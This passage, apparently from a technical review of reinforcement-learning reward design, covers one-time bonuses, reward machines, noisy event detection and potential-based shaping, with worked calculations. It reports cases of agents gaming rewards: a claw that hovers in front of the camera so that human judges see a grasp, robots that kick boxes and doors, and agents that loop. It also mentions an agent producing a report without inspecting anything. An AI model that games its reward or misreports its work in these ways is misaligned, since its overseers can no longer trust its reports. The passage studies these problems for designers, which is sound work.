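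Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions record which achievements an agent has reached, so that the ranking better reflects progress. Training has changed less, and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the reward. It also reports a separate measure of progress, which can show when the score rises but progress does not.

### What carries over to learned rewards

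People wrote the reward formulas in all these cases, so a reader can check them for an amount that the agent can earn twice. The same arithmetic applies to a learned reward, such as the one that favoured the detour in Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example. The environment can also still create loops under a learned reward. If a reward model has been trained to give reward for hitting targets, the agent will still gain by circling through targets that reappear.

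Such a loop is harder to find in a learned reward, because no line of code specifies what earns a reward. The loop may also depend on errors in the reward model, such as different scores for two views of the same scene, and the designer would have to watch the agent to discover them. But designers can retrain a learned reward once they have seen the problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model. OpenAI thought that very little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, though it reported no test of this. It also warned that a neural network might assign high rewards to situations that match no sensible goal.

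Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game Pokémon Red whose reward falls between the two kinds. Its developer, Whidden, wrote the rule by hand, but the reward depended on what the agent had already seen. The program stored reduced copies of past screens and gave a bonus whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept combining into new screens. After Whidden raised the difference needed for a screen to count as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

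Whidden intended each view to earn the bonus only once, but the agent could keep earning it because the program did not recognise scenes it had already rewarded. Any one-time bonus has this weakness if it relies on a camera or a learned stage indicator to identify what the agent has already done.

### Paying each bonus once per episode

If the program can recognise a stage reliably, the obvious fix is to pay its bonus only once per episode, as the Minecraft reward did for each item. An arm that has earned its grasping bonus then gains nothing by dropping the brick and grasping it again. This also limits the total bonus, which makes it much easier to choose a final reward. Three bonuses of 1 add up to at most 3, so at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 10 makes finishing better than never finishing for any agent that can reliably finish within 119 steps.

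The reward code has to record which bonuses it has already given. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write reward code for grid-world tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. They gave the code a small memory that lasts between steps and resets at the end of each episode, so that it could give the bonus for the key only once per episode.

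The agent also needs this information. When the brick is on the table, picking it up earns 1 the first time and nothing afterwards. An agent that observes only the current positions cannot distinguish these situations, so it learns something like an average value for both and may keep returning to a brick that no longer earns anything. Klassen describes a grid world that avoids this problem. The agent must pick up four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal, and the state includes a record of the flags it has collected. The record needs only five values, for zero to four flags. If the agent could collect the flags in any order, the record would need 16 values, and for 12 bonuses in any order it would need 4,096.

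Sometimes the environment records which rewards the agent has already earned. One task in *The NetHack Learning Environment* gives +1 for each map tile the agent uncovers. Once uncovered, a tile normally stays on the map, so the agent can see which parts of a level will earn nothing more.

Even with a perfect memory, Wang and colleagues point out, a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Suppose a direct route reaches a final reward of 10 after ten steps, and another route takes 16 steps but passes a bonus of 1 after eight. At γ = 0.99 the two are worth

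direct route: 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.04

route with the bonus: 0.99⁸ + 10 × 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 9.44

The agent takes the longer route, and would even if it took 20 steps, twice as many as the direct one. This may be what the designer wants if the bonus marks a required step, such as checking a part before fitting it. If the bonus was only meant to help the agent learn, it makes the agent slower for no benefit. Reducing it to 0.5 makes the direct route better again, but a smaller bonus may also help less with learning.

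## Skipping a required stage

A bonus for checking a part before fitting it gives the agent a reason to check, but an agent that skips the check can still earn the reward for fitting. Whether the agent skips the check depends on what the tests for later rewards measure, whether those rewards depend on anything that happened earlier, and how long the check takes.

### Passing a stage test without doing the step

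The best-known case comes from an experiment that replaced a written reward with people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the agent on it. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its claw in the camera's line of sight to an object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips.

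Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera angle. From that angle, a claw hovering in front of an object can look much like a claw grasping it. The agent could learn to hover without any concept of deception, because people preferred clips that looked like grasps and hovering takes far less skill than grasping.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. That solved this particular problem, but the reward still depended on how the grasp looked. For physical robots, Mu and colleagues suggest using touch sensors to test for grasping. Touch is closer to what the designer cares about, although a robot might pass a crude touch test by pressing a finger against the object, much as the upturned brick passed a height test.

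### A success test that never required the step

Mu and colleagues treated grasping the handle as a separate stage of their cabinet task. They still removed all single-door cabinets from the study because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, and agents readily learned to do this from the final reward alone.

The tests correctly counted a kicked door as open, since the definition of success did not include the handle. Agents learned the kick even without the staged reward, so that reward was not the cause. A video of a robot ignoring the handle would therefore be poor evidence against a staged reward unless the designer also found that robots trained on the final reward alone used the handle.

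*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* reports a similar shortcut in robots that carry boxes. Agents trained without a fixed sequence of subtasks tend to kick the box to its destination. The paper counts a delivery as successful if the box ends up within half a metre of the goal in 45 seconds and no robot falls over, so a well-aimed kick could pass. Fragile goods would presumably need a stricter test.

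### Why the order of stages is a fact about history

A designer could add the missing step to the success test, but this works only if the final state shows whether the agent did the step. Suppose an agent in a grid world should take a key from a hook, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal. The door also opens if the agent runs into it. Once the door is open, the simulator puts the key back on its hook, so the final state doesn't show whether the agent used it.

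| | Agent uses the key | Agent forces the door |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Takes key, unlocks door, reaches goal | Forces door, reaches goal |
| Steps | 20 | 12 |
| Final state | At the goal, door open, key on hook | At the goal, door open, key on hook |
| Reward on arrival | 10 | 10 |
| Value at the start, with γ = 0.99 | 8.18 | 8.86 |

If the program computes the reward from the final state alone, both agents get the same reward. Including the last action and the state before it would not change this, because both agents walked the same last few squares. Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward for reaching the goal after unlocking the door with the key is not Markovian, because it depends on the agent's history.

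A designer who foresees the problem can penalise the agent for forcing the door, because the state shows the door opening with no key in the agent's hand. This would not work for a step that leaves no trace. For example, if an agent is supposed to read a gauge before opening a valve, the pipes look the same when the valve opens whether or not the agent has read the gauge.

The designer can also add a bonus for taking the key, but it has to be large enough to make up for the detour. If the agent reaches the key after eight steps, a one-time bonus of 0.5 raises the value of the longer route from 8.18 to 8.64, but forcing the door is still better. A bonus of 1 raises it to 9.10, which makes the longer route better. The break-even bonus is about 0.74, and it would be higher if the key were further away.

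When its robot pushed a package without using its hands, the system in *RDA* attributed this to a similar imbalance between rewards. In Jena and colleagues' grid world, the detour to the red door likewise incurred extra penalties because the agent was penalized at every step.

### Reward machines

A more direct solution is to record the relevant events and make the final reward depend on that record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed a method for this in 2018 and describe it most fully in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine is a small diagram of states joined by arrows, with a starting state and usually one or more terminal states. Each arrow specifies the events that move the machine from one state to another and the reward the agent then receives. A separate piece of code, called the labelling function, reports which events have just occurred.

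For the key and the door, the machine needs two states besides the terminal one. It starts in a state that means "not yet unlocked with the key" and moves to the second when the agent unlocks the door with the key. Reaching the goal ends the episode from either state, but earns the reward of 10 only from the second. Forcing the door is now worth nothing and using the key is still worth 8.18, so the required route is better without a bonus.

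Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the office if it has already been to the coffee machine, and nothing otherwise. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward.

As with one-time bonuses, the agent must be able to observe the record. Adding the machine's state to the agent's observations makes the reward Markovian again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine provides just enough memory for standard learning algorithms to work on a reward that depends on history.

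A machine has finite memory. It can record that an agent has collected three of four flags, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place. This hardly matters for most staged tasks, because the designer knows the number of stages in advance.

Whether a reward machine stops an agent from skipping a stage depends largely on which events it tracks. If the machine for a task with a key and a door changed state when the agent picked up the key, the agent could pick it up, drop it and force the door. The machine guarantees only that the final reward depends on the recorded events, so a robot claw that only appears on camera to grasp an object could still earn the reward if the labelling function relied on that camera.

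Making the final reward conditional on completing the earlier stages can also slow learning. An untrained agent that gets through the flimsy door by chance used to earn 10 and now earns nothing, so it may still need some reward for the earlier stages.

### When the record is wrong

A simulator can report events exactly, but a robot has to estimate them from sensor data. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that received correct rewards during training but had to keep their own record of events using error-prone detectors.

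In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. One nearby square held worthless pyrite, but the robot's detector gave a 60% chance of gold there. A robot that treated this as a definite yes often dug there and then went straight to the depot, skipping the required stage of digging up gold.

Robots that recorded probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made a different mistake. They dug in the same square again and again because they treated each dig as an independent chance of finding gold. If a square has an estimated 30% chance of containing gold, a robot that digs there twice raises its estimate of having found gold to 51%, and after k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. But the square either contains gold or does not, so more digging there should leave the estimate at 30%.

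The same error kept a cleaning robot out of the kitchen it was supposed to clean. In an earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done before the robot arrived. If the robot waits outside for ten steps and treats each step as a new chance, it calculates a 98% probability that the dishes are clean. In the 2024 experiments, the robot often stayed in the foyer while its record listed the chores as probably done.

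In a driving task, an agent had to pass a traffic light to collect a package, and it received a penalty some time after running a red light. The agent could see only forwards, so it could not see the light if it reversed through the junction. A yes-or-no record of violations would then show none, as long as green was the more common colour. Agents with such a record often reversed through red lights, which was faster than waiting.

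None of this was reward hacking, because the rewards were correct. The robot received no reward for bringing pyrite to the depot. But if a designer used the same faulty record to calculate the rewards, the robot would be rewarded for delivering pyrite, and further training would reinforce that behavior.

Li and colleagues had more success with a network that estimated the reward machine's state directly from the whole history. This allowed the network to learn that two digs in one square are not independent evidence. In every task, agents using it learned about as quickly and performed about as well as agents given the machine's true state. For all but the simple gold task, they trained the network on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true state. They note that such data may be hard to get when an important event is rare.

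Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there is not. Only 2 of the 108 squares in their grid have one. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that it has found coffee when the sensor fires is

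(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the signals are false alarms because so many squares have no coffee. A required step that happens once in a long episode has the same problem, so a designer who wants to know whether the agent did it should look at the share of signals that are false alarms, not at the sensor's accuracy.

Parac and colleagues also avoid writing the reward machine by hand. Their program turns the uncertain signals from each episode into several possible sequences of events, then searches for a simple machine that fits the more certain sequences. It searches again when an episode turns out differently than the current machine predicts. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than agents that used a general-purpose memory network to learn what to remember.

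The method assumes that the agent always has information about whether an episode succeeded, for example from a person who judges the result. This limits its use against skipping, because if the judge accepts an episode in which the agent forced the door, the program will learn a machine in which forcing the door is a valid route to the goal.

### Permitting only forward moves between stages

*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, the paper on box-carrying robots that tended to kick their load, enforces the order of stages in another way. It divides the job into seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, including grasping the box, bringing it to the goal, putting it down and letting go. A robot moves to the next stage only when it meets a set condition, and it cannot skip any. It can drop back at some points while picking up or releasing the box, so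 that it learns to recover from a bad grip.

This sequence is much like a reward machine with a single path, but the program adds up the rewards for all the stages, each multiplied by a weight. After every episode, it raises the weights for the stage in which the robot finished and lowers the others towards a small minimum. A robot that kicks the box to the goal without getting ready to grasp it finishes in stage 0, so the reward for moving the box towards the goal shrinks in the next episode. By contrast, in the reward machine for the key and the door, an agent that takes the forbidden route earns nothing from the start.

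Single robots trained this way delivered the box in 93.6% of 500 simulated trials, and pairs of robots in 90.3%. The comparison methods also divided the task into stages, so these figures do not show how much the enforced order reduced kicking.

The rule can cause problems when something undoes the robot's progress. Suppose a robot has brought the box to the goal and a disturbance knocks the box far away. The sequence has no path from that stage back to the beginning, so the original policy may not recover. The researchers trained a second policy to copy the first without any information about stages. It has to judge the situation from its observations, so it can start over when it sees that the box is far away.

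A designer therefore has to decide whether a requirement concerns the past or the present. Once the agent has inspected a part, that remains true, so the program can record it permanently. But a robot that has grasped a box may later drop it, so the program should check that the robot is still holding it. A reward machine can handle both kinds of requirement if the designer includes a transition back to the state before the grasp for when the box is dropped.

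Agents that cannot skip a difficult stage may also linger before it if entering it brings them too little reward. Once two robots have brought the box to the goal, they have to lower it together, the opposite of the lifting they have just learned, and at first they rarely receive any reward for it. According to the paper, training may then favour staying short of the goal and collecting the rewards for approaching it. Raising the weights on those rewards got the robots past this point.

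### When a fixed order forbids a better solution

A designer's list of stages describes one way to do a task, and it may not be the best. In *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families*, Temesgen, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to push objects into position without grasping them. After training on one chair, the robot could push seven other chairs, as well as tables, carts and planters. A reward machine that required a grasp before the object moved would have ruled out pushing, even though some of these objects are too large or awkward to pick up.

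Temesgen and colleagues reward the robot for reaching towards a point near the object mainly early in training, then shift the weight to moving the object to its goal. This suits a stage whose only purpose is to help the robot learn. Success depends on the object's final position and orientation and on whether it is still upright, so the robot can find its own way of pushing.

In *SLAP* (2025), a robot has to fetch an object from a crowded drawer. A planner limited to picking and placing would take out the neighbouring objects one at a time until the gripper could reach the target. *SLAP* instead lets the robot learn shortcuts between the planner's steps. Removing the neighbouring objects is useful only for reaching the target, so a rule that enforced each removal would only make the robot slower.

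A designer often needs to fix only part of the order of subtasks. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish subgoals that must be reached in one fixed sequence from subgoals that can be reached in several. For example, an agent might have to collect a screw and a screwdriver, in either order, before it assembles a shelf. A reward machine can represent this with two paths, one for each order, that meet before the assembly stage.

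It also helps to ask why a step is required. If kicking a box is ruled out because the contents may break, a limit on how hard anything hits the box addresses this directly. The limit would allow a gentle push and would penalise a robot that grasps the box and then drops it. A rule that only requires the robot to grasp the box first would not penalise the drop.

Some steps cannot be replaced by a condition on the result. A safety check, for example, usually changes nothing, and most episodes would end the same way without it. Suppose a check delays a final reward of 10 by five steps, which at γ = 0.99 reduces the reward's discounted value by about 0.49. If one episode in a thousand contains a fault that causes an accident unless the agent checks, the penalty for an accident has to be about 480 before checking is worthwhile. If the simulator never produces a fault, no penalty is large enough,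 and a well-trained agent will skip the check.

The designer still wants the check, because real equipment does fail and an operator may need to know that someone looked. It makes sense to require the check by recording it as an event and withholding the final reward if that event is missing. The event should be the inspection itself, since an agent, including one that works through software tools, may be able to produce a report without inspecting anything.

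## Potential-based shaping and why it removes the gain from lingering

An arm can collect extra reward by continuing to hold its brick, or by repeatedly dropping it and picking it up, because it never loses the reward it has already received. A once-per-episode bonus limits this gain. Potential-based shaping removes it by adding reward for progress, subtracting reward when progress is undone, and subtracting any shaping reward that remains when the episode ends.

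### What the theorem promises

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to completing the task. At each step the agent receives the original reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged. In Klassen's statement of the theorem, every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The potential does not have to be accurate. A poor one may slow learning, but it cannot make a different policy optimal.

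The theorem requires that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and that the potential be a fixed, bounded function of the state. The γ in the formula must be the discount factor used to train the agent. In a task without discounting, the agent must eventually reach a terminal state whatever policy it follows, and that state must have a potential of zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that terminal states also need a potential of zero in discounted tasks if training episodes stop there, which is common practice.

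### Why the added rewards cancel

Over the first three steps of an episode, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, every potential except the first and the last has cancelled:

total added reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

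If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. If the episode ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero at once. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every possible episode, so it also holds on average when the environment is random. For every policy,

return with shaping = original return − Φ(s₀)

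Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best stays 0.1 below it, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen notes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the argument also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings, because the cancellation depends on the path the agent takes, not on what it observes.

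The same reasoning applies to single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If the sum starts at s instead of s₀, the result is

Q*(shaped) = Q*(original) − Φ(s)

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that potential-based shaping cannot change which action is best, because the potential Φ(s) depends only on the state and so lowers the value of every action in that state equally.

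Klassen reaches this identity by another route, through the Bellman equation. In that equation, the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

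The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal values of the shaped task.

### A task with three stages

Suppose the potential is 0 while the brick is on the table (stage 0), 1 while the arm holds it (stage 1) and 2 once it is in position above the second brick (stage 2). Stacking the brick ends the episode, and the terminal state has a potential of 0. Each move takes one step, and γ is 0.99.

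| What the arm does | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in stage 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Enters stage 1 from stage 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
| Waits in stage 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| Falls back from stage 1 to stage 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Enters stage 2 from stage 1 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 | 0.98 |
| Waits in stage 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 2 | −0.02 |
| Stacks the brick from stage 2 | 0.99 × 0 − 2 | −2 |

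An arm that picks up the brick and drops it again earns 0.99 and then loses 1 one step later. The discounted sum is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, and it stays zero however often the arm repeats the loop. An arm that picks up the brick and holds it for ever earns 0.99 and then loses 0.01 at every step, which adds up to a discounted loss of 0.99. An arm that goes straight through the stages gets

0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.99² × 2 = 0

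The policies now differ in value only because of the original reward. If that reward is 10 for stacking the brick, going straight through is worth 9.80 and lingering for ever is worth nothing. In stage 1, without shaping, moving on is worth 9.90, waiting for one step 9.80 and falling back 9.70, provided the arm acts optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers each value by 1, to 8.90, 8.80 and 8.70.

On the final step the arm loses its potential of 2, so it receives 8 instead of 10. If the reward for stacking were only 1, the final step would give −1. Finishing would still be best, because waiting in stage 2 forever gives a discounted total of −0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = −2. The 0.02 lost on each step of waiting adds up to the full potential of the stage, so the arm cannot keep its potential by never finishing.

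An arm that earns 0.25 per step for holding a brick is in effect receiving the shaping reward for a potential of −25, since 0.99 × (−25) + 25 = 0.25. With that potential, the arm would also lose 24.75 when it picked up the brick and gain 25 when it finished. A per-step stage reward leaves out both of these, which is why the final reward had to exceed 25 before finishing was worthwhile. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make a similar point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding the same amount to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential if the task never ends, but it may change the best policy if the task can end, because the terminal state's potential has to be zero.

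### Loops can still earn reward

Under potential-based shaping, single moves around a loop can earn positive added reward, as picking up the brick does, but the theorem rules out a gain in total return from looping. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, correcting the claim people sometimes make that a loop earns no added reward.

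The discounted sum of the added reward around a loop is not always zero. If the arm starts in stage 1, drops the brick and picks it up again, the sum is −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.0199. Waiting in stage 1 for two steps gives the same sum. In general, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), whatever states it passes through, which is the same as waiting in s for L steps.

With negative potentials, an agent receives a positive shaping reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a potential of −1 at the start of a small maze, rising to 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at the start, even by bumping into a wall, receives 0.01 at every step. Over an endless episode, these rewards add up to a discounted total of 1. An agent that reaches the goal also receives a discounted total of 1 from shaping, plus the reward for the goal.

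This can confuse a designer who monitors training by adding up rewards without discounting, because those totals favour the idle agent even though the discounted objective does not. Over 324 steps, the time limit in these mazes, the idle agent collects 3.24 in shaping rewards, while an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1.

### Leaving out the discount factor

It is easy to reward the plain difference in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and forget the γ. In the three-stage task, entering stage 1 then earns 1, falling back costs 1 and waiting is free. A loop from stage 0 to stage 1 and back earns

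1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01

Repeated for ever, this is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.50.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the correct formula in a way that explains the profit:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The last term is the waiting cost, which is −0.01 for a step that ends in stage 1 and −0.02 for one that ends in stage 2. Leaving it out has the same effect as adding a reward of 0.01 for each step in stage 1 and 0.02 for each step in stage 2, which brings back a small incentive to hold the brick.

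Under the plain difference, the arm does better by reaching stage 2 and waiting there than by looping. If it waits, it keeps all the reward it has earned, whereas finishing subtracts 2, so finishing is better only if the final reward is greater than 2. Under the correct formula, any positive final reward is enough.

Whether the mistake matters depends on the size of the potentials. A final reward of 10 outweighs a potential of 2. If the designer instead scores progress from 0 to 100, an arm at 90 would have to give up 90 to earn 10, so it would do better to wait. When γ is included, the scale of the potential doesn't affect which policy is best.

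Without discounting, γ is 1, so the correct shaping reward is the plain difference in potential. In Klassen's example with four positions in a row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a reward of 3 for each move right and a penalty of 3 for each move left.

Reward code written by language models may not follow the formula. Wang and colleagues say that nothing enforces the discount correction in their generated rewards and that some penalize a lack of progress. They therefore claim no guarantee for these rewards.

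A more serious mistake is to reward progress without penalising its loss. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on two small grid mazes, one divided by a wall and the other by a line of lava, each with a single opening. One group of agents received potential-based shaping computed from the straight-line distance to the goal. Another received a bonus whenever that distance shrank and no penalty when it grew. They calculated that an agent in the second group could earn a discounted total of about 2.0 by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, roughly as much as it would earn by reaching the goal.

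None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task, and in tests they looped in almost every episode. With the potential-based version of the same signal, average final success was 97% in the wall maze and 61% in the lava maze. Agents with no shaping did at least as well, at 100% and 76%. The potential-based formula prevented the damage that the one-sided bonus caused, but this particular potential did not help the agents learn.

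### In what sense the formula is necessary

The 1999 paper also contains a converse result, which, as Bahrpeyma explains, means that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. It does not imply that every other bonus does harm.

If two routes from the same state earn total bonuses that differ by 0.2, then in some task the original reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by 0.1, and the bonus reverses the agent's choice. A bonus avoids such reversals in every task only if all routes from a given state earn the same total bonus. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that a bounded reward with this property always has the potential-based form. They compare such a reward to a conservative force, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path.

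A bonus that is not potential-based may still do no harm in a particular task. The bonus of 3 for each move to the right did not change the best policy when γ was 0.99 and the goal was worth 100. If the goal were worth 40, the agent would earn more by moving back and forth forever. A designer who uses such a bonus has to check it against the other rewards, and again whenever one of them changes.

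A designer who knows something about the environment may still need to use the formula. The original proof that the formula is necessary assumed that the designer knew nothing about which moves were possible. Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds in many cases where the designer knows more. For example, the designer may know that the agent moves between neighbouring squares of a grid but not where the walls are. Their main condition is that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

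Stronger assumptions allow other forms of shaping. Bahrpeyma describes generalized reward matching, which records the bonuses the agent receives and deducts their full discounted value before the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at step 20 would require a deduction of about 1.11 at step 30. The deduction depends on the agent's history, not just its current state, but it still cancels the bonus.

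### Why shaping does not prevent skipping

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, even if the designer doesn't want them. If the original reward includes 0.25 per step for holding the brick, adding shaping doesn't change the incentive to hold it. To remove that incentive, the designer has to replace the per-step reward with potential-based shaping.

Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to end in a goal state must come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it. If the original reward is zero everywhere, an arm that stacks the brick and an arm that holds it forever get the same return with shaping, and every policy is optimal.

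The same limit applies to a required step. In the earlier example, using the key was worth 8.18 and forcing the door was worth 8.86. A one-time bonus of 1 for taking the key was enough to make using the key the higher-valued option.

Suppose the designer gives a potential of 1 to every state after the agent has taken the key, up to the end of the episode. The agent earns 0.99 when it takes the key, loses 0.01 at each step after that and loses 1 when it reaches the goal. These amounts cancel once discounted, so the two routes are still worth 8.18 and 8.86. They would be worth the same with a potential of 1,000. The potential therefore adds no gain from lingering and cannot offset the loss from a detour.

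Potential-based shaping has an advantage when the stage indicator is faulty. Suppose the potential rises when the underside of the brick is high enough, so that an upturned brick counts as a grasped one. An arm that turns the brick over gains the potential but later loses it, so turning the brick over does not increase its return. If the original reward relies on the same test, the arm keeps the reward it gains. Designers should therefore take the most care over the tests that determine the original reward.

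To require a step, the designer has to change the original reward, for example with a reward machine. Shaping can then restore some of the guidance lost to the stricter reward. The designer can assign a higher potential to the machine's state after the door is unlocked, which gives the agent an early reward for getting that far. Bahrpeyma notes that the original theorem covers such a fixed potential, as long as the state includes the machine's state.

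The task in which an agent collects four flags in order before going to the goal works this way. Klassen gives a potential for it of

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −4 after the fourth. There is no discounting in this task, so the agent gains 8 for each flag it collects in the right order, on top of the original reward of −1 per step. Reaching a flag too early earns nothing extra, because n does not change. The requirement to collect the flags in order comes from the task itself, and the potential only helps the agent to discover how to meet it.

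## Where the potential-based guarantee stops

When the intermediate potentials in an episode cancel, the potential of the first state and the discounted potential of the last state remain. The agent cannot affect the first term. The guarantee holds only if the second is zero, which it may not be when a time limit ends the episode.

### Time limits

Suppose an arm reaches stage 2, which has a potential of 2, and waits there until the episode stops after 150 steps. With γ = 0.99, its total added reward is

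0.99¹⁵⁰ × 2 − 0 ≈ 0.44

An arm that stacks the brick ends in a terminal state with zero potential, so its added rewards cancel out. An arm that stays in a late stage keeps 0.44 of added reward, which favours staying there over finishing the stack.

An arm that waits in stage 2 with k steps left keeps 2 × 0.99ᵏ, so waiting becomes more attractive as the time limit approaches. A final reward of 10 outweighs this for an arm that stacks reliably. If the final reward is only 1, waiting beats stacking throughout the last 68 steps. Even with a final reward of 10, an arm with one step left earns more on average by waiting if it succeeds less than about one time in five and a failed attempt drops the brick.

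The scale of the potential also matters again. If the designer scores progress from 0 to 100, an arm that stops at 90 keeps about 20 after 150 steps, twice the final reward. Discounting shrinks this leftover as episodes get longer, but without discounting all of the last potential remains. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, about 4% of it remained at the limit of 324 steps.

Grześ's condition solves this by requiring the program to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever ended it. The last step in stage 2 then gives a reward of −2, and the arm that waited gets a total of zero. But if the arm cannot observe the time, waiting in stage 2 usually gives −0.02 and occasionally −2, and nothing in its observations distinguishes the two cases. Its observations should therefore include the remaining time.

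If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the program can instead estimate what the agent would have earned had the episode continued, and add that estimate to the last reward. An accurate estimate for the shaped task is lower than one for the original task by the potential of the last state, so adding it removes the leftover. Using both remedies subtracts the potential twice, which penalises the arm for the progress it had made when time ran out.

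### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training proceeds, for example because a network is still learning it. Earlier proofs assumed that the potential of a state stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to changing potentials with the reward

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent arrives in s, and Φₜ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives in s′. Each state's potential enters the sum once on arrival and leaves it once on departure, with the same value both times.

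Suppose holding the brick has a potential of 3 when the arm picks it up. The program lowers this to 1 while the arm waits for one step, and then the arm drops the brick. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three added rewards are 2.97, then 0.99 × 1 − 3 = −2.01, then −1, and their discounted sum is zero. If the program instead uses the new potential in both terms of the middle reward, that reward is 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, and the arm gains a discounted total of 1.98 by picking up a brick and dropping it.

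This mistake is easy to make in algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes the potential for the state the agent enters but keeps the old one for the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each update uses a valid shaping reward, but the values the agent is trying to learn shift every time the potential changes. The theorem doesn't cover how well an agent will learn while those values keep shifting.

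A potential can also depend on what happened earlier. If it depends only on the time or on a summary such as a count of visits, the designer can add that information to the state, as with a reward machine. A potential based on the agent's value estimates or current policy is harder to justify. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee then applies to an enlarged process that includes the learner, so the best policies of the original task may change.

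### Turning any reward into a potential

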